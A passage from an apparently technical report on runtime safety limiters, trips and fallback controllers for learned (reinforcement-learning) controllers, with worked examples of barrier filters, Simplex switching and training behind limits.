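A fixed clamp or rate limit does not depend on the plant's state. More demanding methods test whether a command is safe in the plant's current state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) requires that every state the plant could reach after the command be safe and leave at least one safe command for the next step. The test may reject a safe command, but it must never accept an unsafe one. This guarantee holds only if the measurements are accurate within known bounds and the model covers all relevant behavior of the real plant.

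Masking applies the test before the controller chooses. Suppose the network picks one of three fan speeds, 40, 70 or 100 per cent, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If 40 per cent is unsafe at the current temperature, the mask sets its probability to zero and raises the other two in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25. As long as the list of permitted speeds is right, the network cannot select an unsafe one.

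Engineers also call this kind of protection a shield, although some shields act after the controller has chosen. Krasowski and colleagues describe one from 2018 that takes a ranked list of commands from the controller and executes the highest-ranked safe one. If no command on the list is safe, it picks a safe command at random.

A mask has to test every available command, so the work grows with their number. If the fans can run at any speed, the engineer needs a compact description of the safe speeds. Krasowski and colleagues scale the full range of requests to fit the safe range. With a full range of 0 to 100 per cent and a safe range of 30 to 70, a request for 60 becomes 54, even though 60 was already safe. Their method also needs both ranges to have the same centre, which can rule out many safe commands.

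Some methods that researchers call masks are not limits. In *CAMEL* (2025), a language model proposes bounds on a controller's commands during training, and the software applies them only part of the time. This may speed up learning, but it can't serve as a limiter because nobody has verified the bounds and they don't apply to every command.

Replacement tests only the command that the controller has chosen and, if it fails, substitutes a safe one. Apart from the test, the engineer needs just one safe command for each state, and for the hall "all fans at 100 per cent" would do. However, the substitute may be far from what the controller requested. If 69 per cent is too low but 70 is enough, a request for 69 still sends the fans to 100. Some versions substitute a random safe command, which helps a controller explore during training but makes little sense in a running plant.

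### Projection to the nearest safe command

Projection replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one, so a request for 69 per cent becomes 70. It changes the command only as much as is needed to make it safe, which is what Hobbs and colleagues ask of an assurance mechanism. But it requires a mathematical description of all the safe commands and a program that can find the nearest one before the next command is due.

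The nearest safe command usually lies on the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that choosing it often left few safe commands for the next step, so a short run of unsafe requests could leave almost none. A limiter that chose commands some way inside the edge would leave more safe commands for the next step.

Projection also makes different requests look the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. In the hall, requests for 10 and for 69 per cent both become 70, and the plant behaves identically, so a controller in training receives the same reward for either. Anyone who watches only the plant also can't tell a controller that is slightly off from one that has gone badly wrong. The limiter should therefore record every request and the size of each correction.

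### A barrier filter, worked through

A safety filter is a limiter that uses a model of the plant to work out which commands are safe. One widely used kind relies on a control barrier function, which turns the question into a single inequality. Imagine a trolley on a straight track that ends at 10 metres. The trolley is at position *x* and the controller commands its velocity *u*, so *x*′ = *u*. Let

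*h*(*x*) = 10 − *x*,

the distance left. The safe region is *h*(*x*) ≥ 0.

To keep the trolley in that region, it is enough to stop *h* from falling when *h* is zero. But a rule that applies only at the exact edge is of little practical use, as Hobbs and colleagues note, so the filter applies a graded version everywhere:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. (In general, α can be any function that is zero at zero and increases with *h*.) Far from the edge *h* may fall quickly, near it only slowly, and at the edge not at all. Even if *h* always falls as fast as the rule allows, it follows *h*(0)*e*<sup>−α*t*</sup>, which never reaches zero.

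For the trolley, d*h*/d*t* = −*u*, and the rule becomes

*u* ≤ α(10 − *x*).

With α = 0.5 per second, the trolley may move towards the end at up to 1 metre a second when *x* = 8 and up to 0.25 when *x* = 9.5. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the one requested. At 8 metres, it cuts a request for 3 metres a second to 1, but does not change a request for 0.6 or for any speed in reverse. When there are several commands at once, finding the closest permitted set is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, if the plant's state changes at a rate that depends linearly on the commands.

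A larger α lets the trolley keep its speed for longer and then slows it more abruptly. The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system faced a similar choice and settled it with a 1995 study, described by Hobbs and colleagues, in which pilots flew towards the ground and began to recover when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

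So far the trolley has reached each commanded velocity instantly, but a real trolley takes time to brake. To follow the filter's limit down from 1 metre per second at *x* = 8, the trolley must decelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared. If its brakes can manage only 0.2 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 metres to stop but has only 2 metres available.

When the command is an acceleration, the inequality above stops working, because d*h*/d*t* then contains the velocity but not the command. The engineer has to build the stopping distance into *h*. Hobbs and colleagues do this for an equivalent problem, and in the trolley's terms the result, while it moves towards the end, is

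*h* = 2*a*(10 − *x*) − *v*²,

where *v* is the velocity and *a* the strongest braking. With *a* = 0.2, the highest safe speed at 8 metres is about 0.89 metres a second. Finding such a function is easy for a trolley and hard for a complicated plant. Hobbs and colleagues call the search for a large enough safe set the key challenge of the method.

### A filter that runs every three seconds

The guarantee relies on the filter calculating and applying its command continuously, as *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) makes explicit. A computer instead calculates a command and holds it until it calculates the next. Suppose the filter for the first trolley, which reaches its commanded velocity at once, runs every three seconds. When the trolley is at 8 metres, the filter's rule permits 1 metre a second. Three seconds later the trolley is at 8 + 3 × 1 = 11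 metres, one metre past the end of the track, even though the command satisfied the rule when the filter calculated it.

If the trolley moves as fast as the rule permits for an interval Δ*t*, the distance left changes from *h* to

*h* − α*h*Δ*t* = (1 − αΔ*t*)*h*.

This stays at zero or above only if αΔ*t* ≤ 1, and here αΔ*t* is 1.5. The engineer can run the filter at least every two seconds or lower α to one-third per second. Otherwise, on a track with some room beyond the 10-metre mark and a controller that always asks for more than the filter permits, the trolley moves like this:

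| Time | Position | Highest permitted velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 m | 1 m/s |
| 3 s | 11 m | −0.5 m/s |
| 6 s | 9.5 m | 0.25 m/s |
| 9 s | 10.25 m | −0.125 m/s |

The overshoots shrink because αΔ*t* is below 2. Above 2 they would grow.

For more complex plants, *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) proposes a rule for how much *h* may change from one calculation to the next, with a buffer for what the plant does in between. If the rule lets *h* fall by at most half in each interval, the trolley at 8 metres may go no further than 9 metres in the next three seconds, which limits its speed to one-third of a metre a second. The trolley needs no buffer because it moves steadily, but a plant that can swing out and back between two calculations does.

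*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) accepts small violations instead. It proves that the plant stays inside a slightly enlarged region as long as the error from holding each command is small enough, and fast sampling keeps that error small. The engineer must make the original region small enough that the enlarged one is still safe.

### When no command is permitted

A filter can run out of permitted commands. Abate and Coogan (2020), in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances*, study filters for plants that outside forces can push around. Their basic rule has to hold for every possible disturbance, although in many cases the filter need check only the extremes. If wind can push the trolley towards the end at up to 0.5 metres a second, the rule becomes

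*u* ≤ 0.5(10 − *x*) − 0.5.

At 9.5 metres the trolley must now reverse at 0.25 metres a second or more. If its motor can't reverse faster than 0.3 metres a second, no command the motor can carry out satisfies the rule beyond 9.6 metres. The guarantee doesn't cover this trolley because, as Abate and Coogan point out, it requires a permitted command in every state.

The gap matters because a steady wind can carry the trolley into it even when the filter works correctly. At 9.6 metres the motor is in full reverse, but the trolley still drifts forward at 0.2 metres a second and reaches the end two seconds later. A motor that could reverse at 0.5 metres a second would prevent this.

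The limiter can also run out of allowed commands if two rules can each be satisfied alone but not together, or if a worn motor is weaker than the model assumes. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors also sometimes left their projection method without a solution.

The engineer has to decide beforehand what the limiter sends in such a case. If it passes the request through, the protection disappears just when it is needed. Repeating the last command is little better, since that command may have brought the trolley to this point. The limiter can send whichever command comes closest to satisfying the rule, here full reverse, but that is no longer guaranteed to be enough.

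The event should therefore start the trip immediately. A trip that waits for the trolley to pass its own threshold may lose the two seconds in which an emergency brake could still work. Meanwhile, the limiter should keep sending the least bad command. The trip still needs its own sensor and threshold, because a limiter that has crashed can't report anything. Hobbs and colleagues suggest monitoring for missing "heartbeats", regular signals that a component is running. A missing heartbeat from the limiter is also a good reason to trip.

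Tripping on every numerical failure would be excessive. Some filters plan several commands ahead and can keep following the previous plan if one calculation fails, but this is safe only if the plan ends in a state where a fallback controller can hold the plant. Without such a plan, there is no sound basis for delaying the trip.

### Chattering

A limiter that replaces commands can switch on and off many times a second, which engineers call chattering. Suppose a limiter passes the controller's commands up to the 9-metre mark and reverses the trolley at 0.5 metres a second beyond it. The controller keeps commanding 1 metre a second forward, and the limiter runs ten times a second. At the mark, the trolley repeatedly moves forward for one step and back for two, so its motor changes direction six or seven times a second. Hobbs and colleagues list worn actuators, interruptions to other components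 and uncomfortable passengers among the results of chattering.

Hysteresis, which the hall's limiter already has, slows the switching. If the trolley has to move back to 8.5 metres before the controller regains command, each cycle takes 1.5 seconds. But the switching continues as long as the controller makes the same request. A latch on the limiter stops the switching but keeps the controller out of action for longer.

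Blending removes the sudden switch. The limiter could mix the two commands between 8 and 9 metres, giving the reverse command more weight as the trolley advances. The trolley would then come to rest at about 8.7 metres, where the two commands cancel out. The barrier filter has a similar effect, because its speed limit falls gradually to zero. In a simulation by Hobbs and colleagues, barrier filters were smoother than filters that switch to full braking, and slightly more cautious because of the α term. Slow sampling can undo this benefit, as in the table above, where the filter's commands to the trolley alternate between forwards and backwards.

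### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane. They used five training algorithms, with ten random starting points for each, and the same set of safe states for every method. The differences between the methods were clearer on the drone task. The scores below are averages over 30 flights after training, for controllers that received no penalty for unsafe requests. Scores closer to zero are better.

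| Training algorithm | No filter | Masking | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| PPO, continuous commands | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| PPO, discrete commands | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |

None of the filtered controllers broke a safety limit. Without a filter, the violation rate was 0.95 for TD3 and 0.94 for PPO with continuous commands. PPO with discrete commands had no violations in these flights even without a filter, and it scored best without one. So a filter can reduce performance when the controller happens to stay within the limits, although 30 flights without a violation don't guarantee that the next flight will be safe.

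Replacement did best on average across the five algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it. But each of the three methods outperforms the other two in one row of the table, and some of the gaps are small. With TD3, masking leads replacement by 0.03, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04.

The methods differed more in how often they changed the controller's commands. With SAC, another of the five algorithms, projection changed 52 per cent of commands and random replacement only 5 per cent. Action aliasing may partly explain this, since it gives a controller in training little feedback to guide it back towards safe requests.

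Every filtered controller in the benchmark learned with its filter in place, so the scores reflect the training as well as the filter. This makes the ranking hard to apply to a controller that was trained elsewhere and then put behind a limiter. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection because of its complexity and numerical trouble, but they make an exception for engineers who already have a barrier function. That exception applies to a plant as simple as the trolley. When nobody can write down the plant's safe region, it is more realistic to replace the controller's action with a single well-tested command, though the engineer has to accept the jump.

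## Building the outer trip and the fallback behind it

After a trip shuts off the learned controller, a fallback has to run the plant, so the trip must act while the fallback can still handle the plant's state. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which was about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. Simplex pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one, and a verified decision module switches between them.

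The computer scientist Lui Sha made the general case for the design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Sha explains the idea with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose engineers can verify a slow program but not a fast, complicated one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter items, and they set a timer. If it finishes in time and a quick check finds the list in order, the system uses the result. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list, so the answer is always right, whatever the fast program does.

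A steering command is harder to check, because often nobody can say whether it is correct. Sha therefore checks the state that the command would lead to. The system rejects any command that might take the plant outside the region where the simple controller can stabilise it, and executes all the others, good or bad. In his example, the Boeing 777, the secondary controller uses control laws first developed for the 747, and the aircraft should stay within that controller's stability envelope even while the much more complex normal controller is in control.

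Sha wants engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it still works under every fault they have assumed. The first two are difficult when everything shares one computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash the fallback or the decision module, which leaves the plant unprotected. Sha mentions putting the verified part on a separate programmable chip as one remedy. In the server hall, this is a reason to give the thermostat its own hardware instead of running it on the network's computer.

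### Why the switch has to act early

For a trip, the safe set contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the plant within its constraints. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls these states "recoverable" and uses "admissible" for any state that satisfies the constraints. The trip has to act before the plant leaves the recoverable states, even if the plant is not yet close to violating a constraint.

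Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 metres a second towards a stationary lorry, and the fallback brakes in a straight line at 5 metres per second squared. (All figures for the car are illustrative.) The brakes take hold half a second after the switch to the fallback. The car covers 10 metres in that time and another 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. Once the car is 49 metres from the lorry, switching to the fallback can no longer prevent a collision.

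The switch can't wait until 50 metres either, because the decision module checks only every 0.1 seconds, and the controller may accelerate between checks. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for one more step, the car covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 metres a second. The fallback then needs

20.2 × 0.5 + 20.2²/(2 × 5) = 50.9 metres,

which makes 52.9 metres in all. The switch must therefore act at about 53 metres.

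*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the common shortcut of shrinking the recoverable region by the state's fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the step length. It gives the same answer here. While the car accelerates, the gap closes at 20 metres a second and the stopping distance grows at 9, so the margin shrinks by 29 metres a second, or 2.9 metres in a step.

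The calculation assumes that the car holds its speed during the half-second before the brakes engage. If it instead keeps accelerating on the old command, it needs about 57 metres to stop. Measuring only the braking distance would miss this, so the hand-over needs its own test.

Simulating the learned controller a short way ahead, and switching to the fallback if the simulation ends in a collision, works only if the look-ahead is long enough for the car to stop. At a steady 20 metres a second, a one-second look-ahead triggers the switch when the lorry is 20 metres away. The car travels 10 metres before the brakes take hold and then hits the lorry at 17 metres a second. A look-ahead of 2.5 seconds would be just enough at this speed, ignoring the time between checks. At 30 metres a second, the car needs 105 metres to stop, so the look-ahead would have to be at least 3.5 seconds.

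Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) prove in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that switching at the edge of a recoverable region is safe, but switching at the edge of the admissible region is not. In their simulations of vehicles following a leader, two common look-ahead methods sometimes broke the safety limits. In most of those tests, the methods checked against the unsafe states because the recoverable region was too hard to calculate.

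They also show that the safe rule can be stricter than necessary. In their example, the untrusted controller alternates between two harmless states, but the fallback would cause an accident if it took over in the second, so the rule never lets the untrusted controller run. That is wasteful if somebody knows that the controller will always return to the first state, but usually nobody knows this about a learned controller.

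### Regions calculated in advance and simulation during operation

The decision module must be able to tell whether a state is recoverable. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) distinguish explicit methods, which define the safe region beforehand, from implicit ones, which simulate the fallback while the plant is running.

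Checking an explicit region can take very little computation. For a small spacecraft approaching another, Dunlap and colleagues set a speed limit of 0.2 metres a second at contact, plus about 0.41 metres a second for every 100 metres of distance, so the decision module has to evaluate little more than one inequality. In early Simplex designs, according to *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), the region was an ellipse around the verified controller's operating point. An ellipse is easy to test but rarely matches the shape of the true recoverable region, so it leaves out many states from which the fallback could recover. For a complicated plant, engineers may be unable to write down a usable region at all.

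An implicit method works without such a description. It predicts what the plant would do under the fallback from the current state, and accepts that state if the prediction stays within the constraints. Strictly, the prediction would have to run forever, but in practice it runs until the plant reaches a terminal set, a group of states in which the fallback is already known to hold the plant indefinitely. For the car, that means standing still in a safe place. The fallback takes 4.5 seconds to get there from 20 metres a second, so a three-second simulation would reject a recoverable state. A longer simulation accepts more states but takes more computing time.

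The simulation is also only as accurate as its model. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 77 metres to stop, not 50. A cautious engineer therefore simulates the weakest braking and the largest sensor error the car could plausibly have. The decision module also needs a rule for when the simulation doesn't finish before the next command is due. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) mentions designs that use a stored safe sequence of commands in that case.

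Engineers disagree about how thoroughly they must verify the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues describe one school that puts most of the verification effort into the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback. The second approach makes sense if the system simulates each fallback manoeuvre before relying on it, because the simulation has to show only that this manoeuvre works from its starting state. Safety then depends on the simulator and on the assumption that the fallback will behave in reality as it did in the simulation.

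### Three filters built around a fallback

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that simulate a fallback: model predictive shielding, gatekeeper and backup control barrier functions. A railway crossing shows the difference between the first two. A car is travelling at a steady 20 metres a second towards rails that lie 60 to 90 metres ahead, and no train is due. The fallback may stop the car anywhere except on the rails. If it took over now, the car would stop 50 metres ahead, and each 0.1-second step moves this stopping point 2 metres forward.

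At every step, model predictive shielding predicts the car's path under the learned controller for one step and under the fallback from then on. If the whole path satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal set, the learned controller runs for that step. If not, the fallback takes over, which is safe because the previous check showed that the fallback works from the current state. After 0.4 seconds, the fallback would stop the car 58 metres from where it began, but after one more step under the learned controller, the car would stop on the rails. So the fallback brakes, and the car stops 2 metres short of an empty crossing. The car can never cross, because at some step on the way over, its next stopping point would always lie on the rails.

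Gatekeeper makes the same prediction for many different switching times, up to a chosen horizon, and looks for the latest one that ends safely:

*T*<sub>S</sub>* = the largest *T*<sub>S</sub> between 0 and *T*<sub>H</sub> for which the path is valid.

If that time is greater than zero, the learned controller continues. At the 58-metre mark, gatekeeper finds that switching 1.7 seconds later would stop the car at 92 metres, beyond the rails, so it lets the car drive on. But if the horizon *T*<sub>H</sub> is 1.5 seconds, it finds no valid switching time and brakes, as model predictive shielding does.

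Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, since the single switching time that model predictive shielding uses is one of those that gatekeeper tries. Both model predictive shielding and backup barrier functions judge the controller by whether the fallback manoeuvre would work if it started almost immediately, a problem that Kim and colleagues call "safety evaluation on backup". Both methods therefore abandon a good plan when the fallback is about to stop working, even if the controller's own path is clear and the fallback isn't needed.

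A backup control barrier function is a limiter, not a trip. It simulates the fallback to define the recoverable region, then calculates how the current command would change the safety margin at each point along the fallback's path. After that, it works like an ordinary barrier filter.

For the car approaching the lorry, assume that the brakes take hold at once, so that stopping takes 40 metres. The smallest margin is at the point where the car stops, and equals the gap minus 40 metres. If the margin may shrink by at most its own size each second, the filter imposes these limits at 20 metres a second:

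| Distance to the lorry | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| 68 m | 2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 0 |
| 50 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

A switch that checks every 0.1 seconds would not intervene until about 43 metres, when it would brake fully. Dunlap and colleagues note that such barrier filters typically use the same verified fallback as switching filters. One well-tested manoeuvre can therefore both define the inner limit and take over after the trip, but an error in it would affect both layers.

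Kim and colleagues tested the three filters in simulation on two tasks. In the first, a robot had to travel along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor moved through it at twice the robot's top speed, and the fallback was to hide in a side pocket. In the second, a car drove along a clear lane with a moving obstacle beside it, and the fallback was to change to an empty lane further over.

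| Filter | Corridor: share of time controller left alone | Goal reached | Motorway: share of time controller left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

Under the first two filters, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. Under gatekeeper, it hid once, let the obstacle pass and then went on. Gatekeeper's longer search took 10.9 milliseconds on average in the corridor, compared with 1.3 for model predictive shielding. A version of gatekeeper that tried all the switching times in parallel also took 1.3. The results average only five trials per task, and all three filters depend on a good fallback and an accurate model.

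These results also call for caution because the tests used conventional controllers, which the filter could simulate accurately. During the 1.7 seconds at the crossing, gatekeeper relies on the controller to follow the path that gatekeeper predicted. If a learned controller crashes or changes its plan halfway across, and the fallback brakes, the car stops on the rails.

An older design, described by Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, partly solves this problem. It also lets the controller leave the region where the fallback is known to work, but only if the controller first submits a complete sequence of commands leading back. The assurance mechanism simulates the sequence and stores it. If the controller later fails to supply a new valid sequence, the mechanism carries out the stored one, and the fallback takes over when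 it ends. At the crossing, the car would finish driving over the rails on stored commands and then brake. This removes the dependence on the controller but not on the model, because a sequence calculated seconds earlier may no longer suit the road.

### How readily to trip

Every switching rule trades off tripping too often against tripping too late. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, quantify this tradeoff for a six-rotor drone whose fallback cuts the thrust and opens a parachute. They train the switch by trial and error, with a penalty of 1 for leaving the permitted flight region and a smaller penalty, α, for opening the parachute. If the switch had only one chance to act and the parachute always worked, the best rule would be to open it when the probability of leaving the region exceeded α. With α at 0.05, that threshold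 is one in 20. To choose α, the drone's owner therefore has to decide how many unnecessary parachute landings to accept to prevent one departure from the region.

They require the switch to be easy to verify, so they don't use a deep neural network. Their switch adds up a few weighted quantities, such as the drone's velocity, the wind, and the direction and distance of the nearest boundary. In their experiments it did better than a hand-designed rule.

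Miller and colleagues take the opposite course and train neural networks with between half a million and two million adjustable numbers to do the switching. Their theory sets the penalty for an accident at

*r*<sub>max</sub> / (γ<sup>*n*</sup>(1 − γ)),

where *r*<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward for one step, γ the factor by which each later step counts for less, and *n* the number of states. In practice they use the number of steps in a run for *n*. With their γ of 0.995 and runs of 150 steps, the penalty is about 424 times the largest reward for a step. An endless run without accidents earns at most 200 times that reward, so no amount of good performance can make up for an accident. The best possible policy under these rewards is therefore safe, if a safe one exists.

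The trained switches caused no accidents in the tests and often let the untrusted controller run far more than the look-ahead methods did. But training does not always find the best policy, and in two scenarios a look-ahead method used the untrusted controller more. The proof covers only the ideal policy, not the trained network. It makes little sense to base an outer trip on a second network that is as hard to check as the first. A learned switch would be easier to justify inside a simpler trip that does not depend on it.

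### What a hazard analysis found

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, examined a planned flight test before the system was built. A neural network would fly an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one, while a barrier filter kept it clear of the other aircraft and inside the approved airspace. Outside the filter, an envelope monitor would track quantities such as airspeed, load and the angle of the wings to the airflow. If any went out of range, the monitor would hand control to a safety pilot on board, who could also take over at any time. In this report's terms, the filter is the limiter, the monitor is the trip and the pilot is the fallback.

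The method identifies harm that could follow if a signal between components is wrong, missing, early, late or of the wrong duration. The resulting requirements include a direct link from the limiter to the trip. If a fault prevents the limiter from correcting an unsafe command, the limiter must send an error signal that automatically switches control to the pilot, and must tell the pilot about the switch.

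At the start of a test, the software also has to check that the aircraft is far enough from the boundary and from its leader before the network takes control, because the limiter's guarantee holds only from a safe starting point. The same problem arises if someone moves the airspace boundary during the flight, so the analysis assumes that this happens only while the pilot is flying.

The two layers can also conflict. The limiter checks distance and position, while the monitor checks how hard the aircraft is manoeuvring. A sharp turn away from the leader could satisfy the limiter but trip the monitor, which would hand the aircraft to the pilot mid-escape. The requirements therefore keep the limiter's manoeuvres within the flight envelope. It remained an open question how much room the limiter needs so that the monitor doesn't keep ending the test.

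The limiter does not cover some rules, such as staying out of the leader's jet wash, and the pilot has to know that nothing automatic enforces them. But a distracted, overloaded or unconscious pilot could contribute to five of the six hazards on the list.

Since this is an analysis of a design, it gives no failure rates and can't show that the list is complete. The designers still have to decide how often the limiter may miss an unsafe command or correct a safe one. The analysis is valuable because it found faults in the connections between components that tests of each component alone would probably have missed.

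### Latching and return to service

Dunlap and colleagues arrange the layers by how long each stays in charge. Plan A is the primary controller. Plan B, which may be a limiter or a quick switch, is unlatched, so control can pass back and forth often. Plan C hands control to a backup and stays latched until a specified condition holds, for example while people investigate strange behaviour. Plan D, also latched, acts at once to prevent the loss of the craft. Their example is sun-safe mode, in which a spacecraft points its solar panels at the sun and waits for instructions.

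The car shows why an outer trip should normally latch. If the trip activates at 53 metres and the car brakes, it stops about 3 metres from the lorry. Without a latch, the learned controller could regain command immediately, because a stationary car can safely move a few centimetres. The car would repeatedly creep forward, trip and stop until it was almost touching the lorry. Each trip would be correct, but the controller would still be unable to detect the lorry.

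Some fallbacks rule out a return to the learned controller. Once the drone's parachute is open, the drone cannot resume its flight. In the design by Abate and colleagues, the fallback keeps control permanently after a fault, so the design needs no rule for returning control. A thermostat can run a server hall for months, so its owners can also wait before switching back. Returning quickly matters most when the fallback wastes money or can last only a short time. A fallback that runs on a battery also needs a second safe state for when the battery is empty.

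Before the learned controller returns, the plant should be inside the recoverable region by a wider margin than the one that caused the trip. In the server hall, that might mean an hour below 27 °C (again illustrative). A cool hall shows only that the thermostat works, so somebody also has to repair the limiter, or the hall will go back into service without that layer of protection.

While the thermostat controls the fans, the network can run in the background, receiving measurements and producing commands that aren't applied. If it commands idle fans in a hot hall, it isn't ready. Sensible commands are weaker evidence that it is ready, because the thermostat keeps the hall in ordinary conditions and the network may fail only in unusual ones. A network that keeps a memory of past measurements may also need a restart, since the last measurements in that memory come from the events that led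 to the trip.

The person who resets the trip should be able to see its cause and have the authority to refuse. In the planned flight test, a test engineer switches the network on, while the safety pilot flies between tests and can take control during them, so someone who wants a result from the network can't keep the pilot from overriding it. An automatic reset is reasonable when the cause is known, harmless and over, such as a brief loss of data. Automatic resets should still be limited, say to one a day, because a fault that keeps clearing itself still needs repair. The learned controller must not be able to send the reset.

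Switching between the learned controller and the fallback can disturb the plant in either direction. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) lists abrupt transitions as a main problem of Simplex and proposes a weighted mixture of the two controllers' commands. This works for fan speeds, but it is dangerous for a car whose learned controller steers left around an obstacle while the fallback steers right, because the average goes straight into the obstacle. The fallback's verification also no longer holds once its commands are mixed with those of an unverified controller. A safer approach is for the fallback to start from the current position of the fans or valves and move them at a limited rate, provided that the thresholds allow for the delay.

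### When there is no safe state to go to

A trip is easiest to design if the plant is safe when it does nothing. The docking spacecraft nearly meets this condition. Dunlap and colleagues give it a set of "parking orbits", elliptical paths around the other craft on which it can stay without using fuel. Their figures imply that one circuit takes about 102 minutes, which gives people on the ground plenty of time to think.

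A robot that balances on two legs or two wheels has no such state while it is standing. If its weight sits 1 metre above the ground and it leans by 2 degrees when the power goes off (illustrative figures), the lean grows roughly as

θ(*t*) = 2° × cosh(3.13*t*),

with *t* in seconds, and reaches 20 degrees in about one second. An emergency stop that cuts the power, which is the right response for a saw or a conveyor belt, makes this machine fall on whoever is next to it. Its fallback has to keep the motors running long enough to crouch or sit down, and only then cut the power. That means the fallback needs working motors, balance sensors and a battery, some of which may be what failed. The power switch is still useful as a backstop, but people have to stay out of the area where the robot could land.

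For a road vehicle, the safe state depends on what has just happened. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but the only safe action with a person caught by the car was to stay still.

A better simulation of the manoeuvre would not have helped unless it included the person. Before using a fallback that moves the vehicle, the system therefore needs separate evidence that the way is clear, including under the car. After any contact that the sensors can't explain, staying put until someone has looked would be more cautious, but on a railway crossing it could be fatal. An engineer choosing between the two fallbacks needs a small set of conditions that the car can reliably detect, and has to accept that some situations will fit none of them.

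Other fallbacks depend on remote staff. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars waited for remote confirmation before going on. A short wait matters little for one car at one junction, but a power cut affects many junctions at once. Suppose, for illustration, that the cars send 100 requests a minute and 20 remote workers take 30 seconds to answer each one, or 40 a minute in total. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes, possibly in the way of a fire engine.

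The company therefore needs enough remote workers for the highest simultaneous demand, not just the average. Since no company can staff for every emergency, the car also needs a limit on how long it waits for an answer and a fallback it can carry out without one, such as stopping at the nearest clear kerb. It must check for people around and under it before doing this, as it would for any other pull-over.

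## Training a controller behind its limits

Many learned controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, in which software tries out commands, usually in a simulation, and adjusts the controller towards those that earn a higher reward. If a limiter is active during training, the controller may learn to rely on it for ordinary braking or cooling. If the limiter later fails, the plant is left with a controller that never learned to do either.

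Engineers can train the controller without the limiter and add the limiter afterwards, but then the controller has not been trained with the limiter's corrections. They can also train with the limiter active, optionally lowering the reward whenever it intervenes. On a real plant, the limiter has to be active from the start because the controller issues nearly random commands early in training.

### What goes into the training record

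After each step, the training software records the plant's state, a command, the reward and the next state. Suppose the cooling network requests a fan speed of 10 per cent at 33 °C, the limiter sends 80 per cent instead, and the hall cools. (All figures for the hall and for the cart below are illustrative.) If the software records the request, the data link 10 per cent at 33 °C with cooling, which is true only while the limiter works. If it records the command carried out, the data correctly link 80 per cent with cooling but do not show that 10 per cent would have been dangerous. A penalty adds that information, because the software then records the request for 10 per cent with a lower reward.

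Which command to record also depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn from commands that the current version of the controller chose, while off-policy algorithms such as SAC can also learn from commands that something else chose. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), an on-policy algorithm must therefore record the controller's request, while an off-policy one can record either the request or the command applied after the limits.

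An experiment by Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, fits this rule. They trained controllers to balance a pendulum for 200 steps and, in one version, recorded the filter's commands in place of the controller's own. In that version, SAC controllers lasted all 200 steps with or without the filter. PPO controllers lasted 200 steps with the filter, which intervened about 28 times a run, but averaged only 65 without it. Hamilton and colleagues attribute PPO's trouble with these records to a lack of exploration near the limits. Another likely cause is the mismatch between the records and the algorithm.

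### A controller that brakes with its limiter

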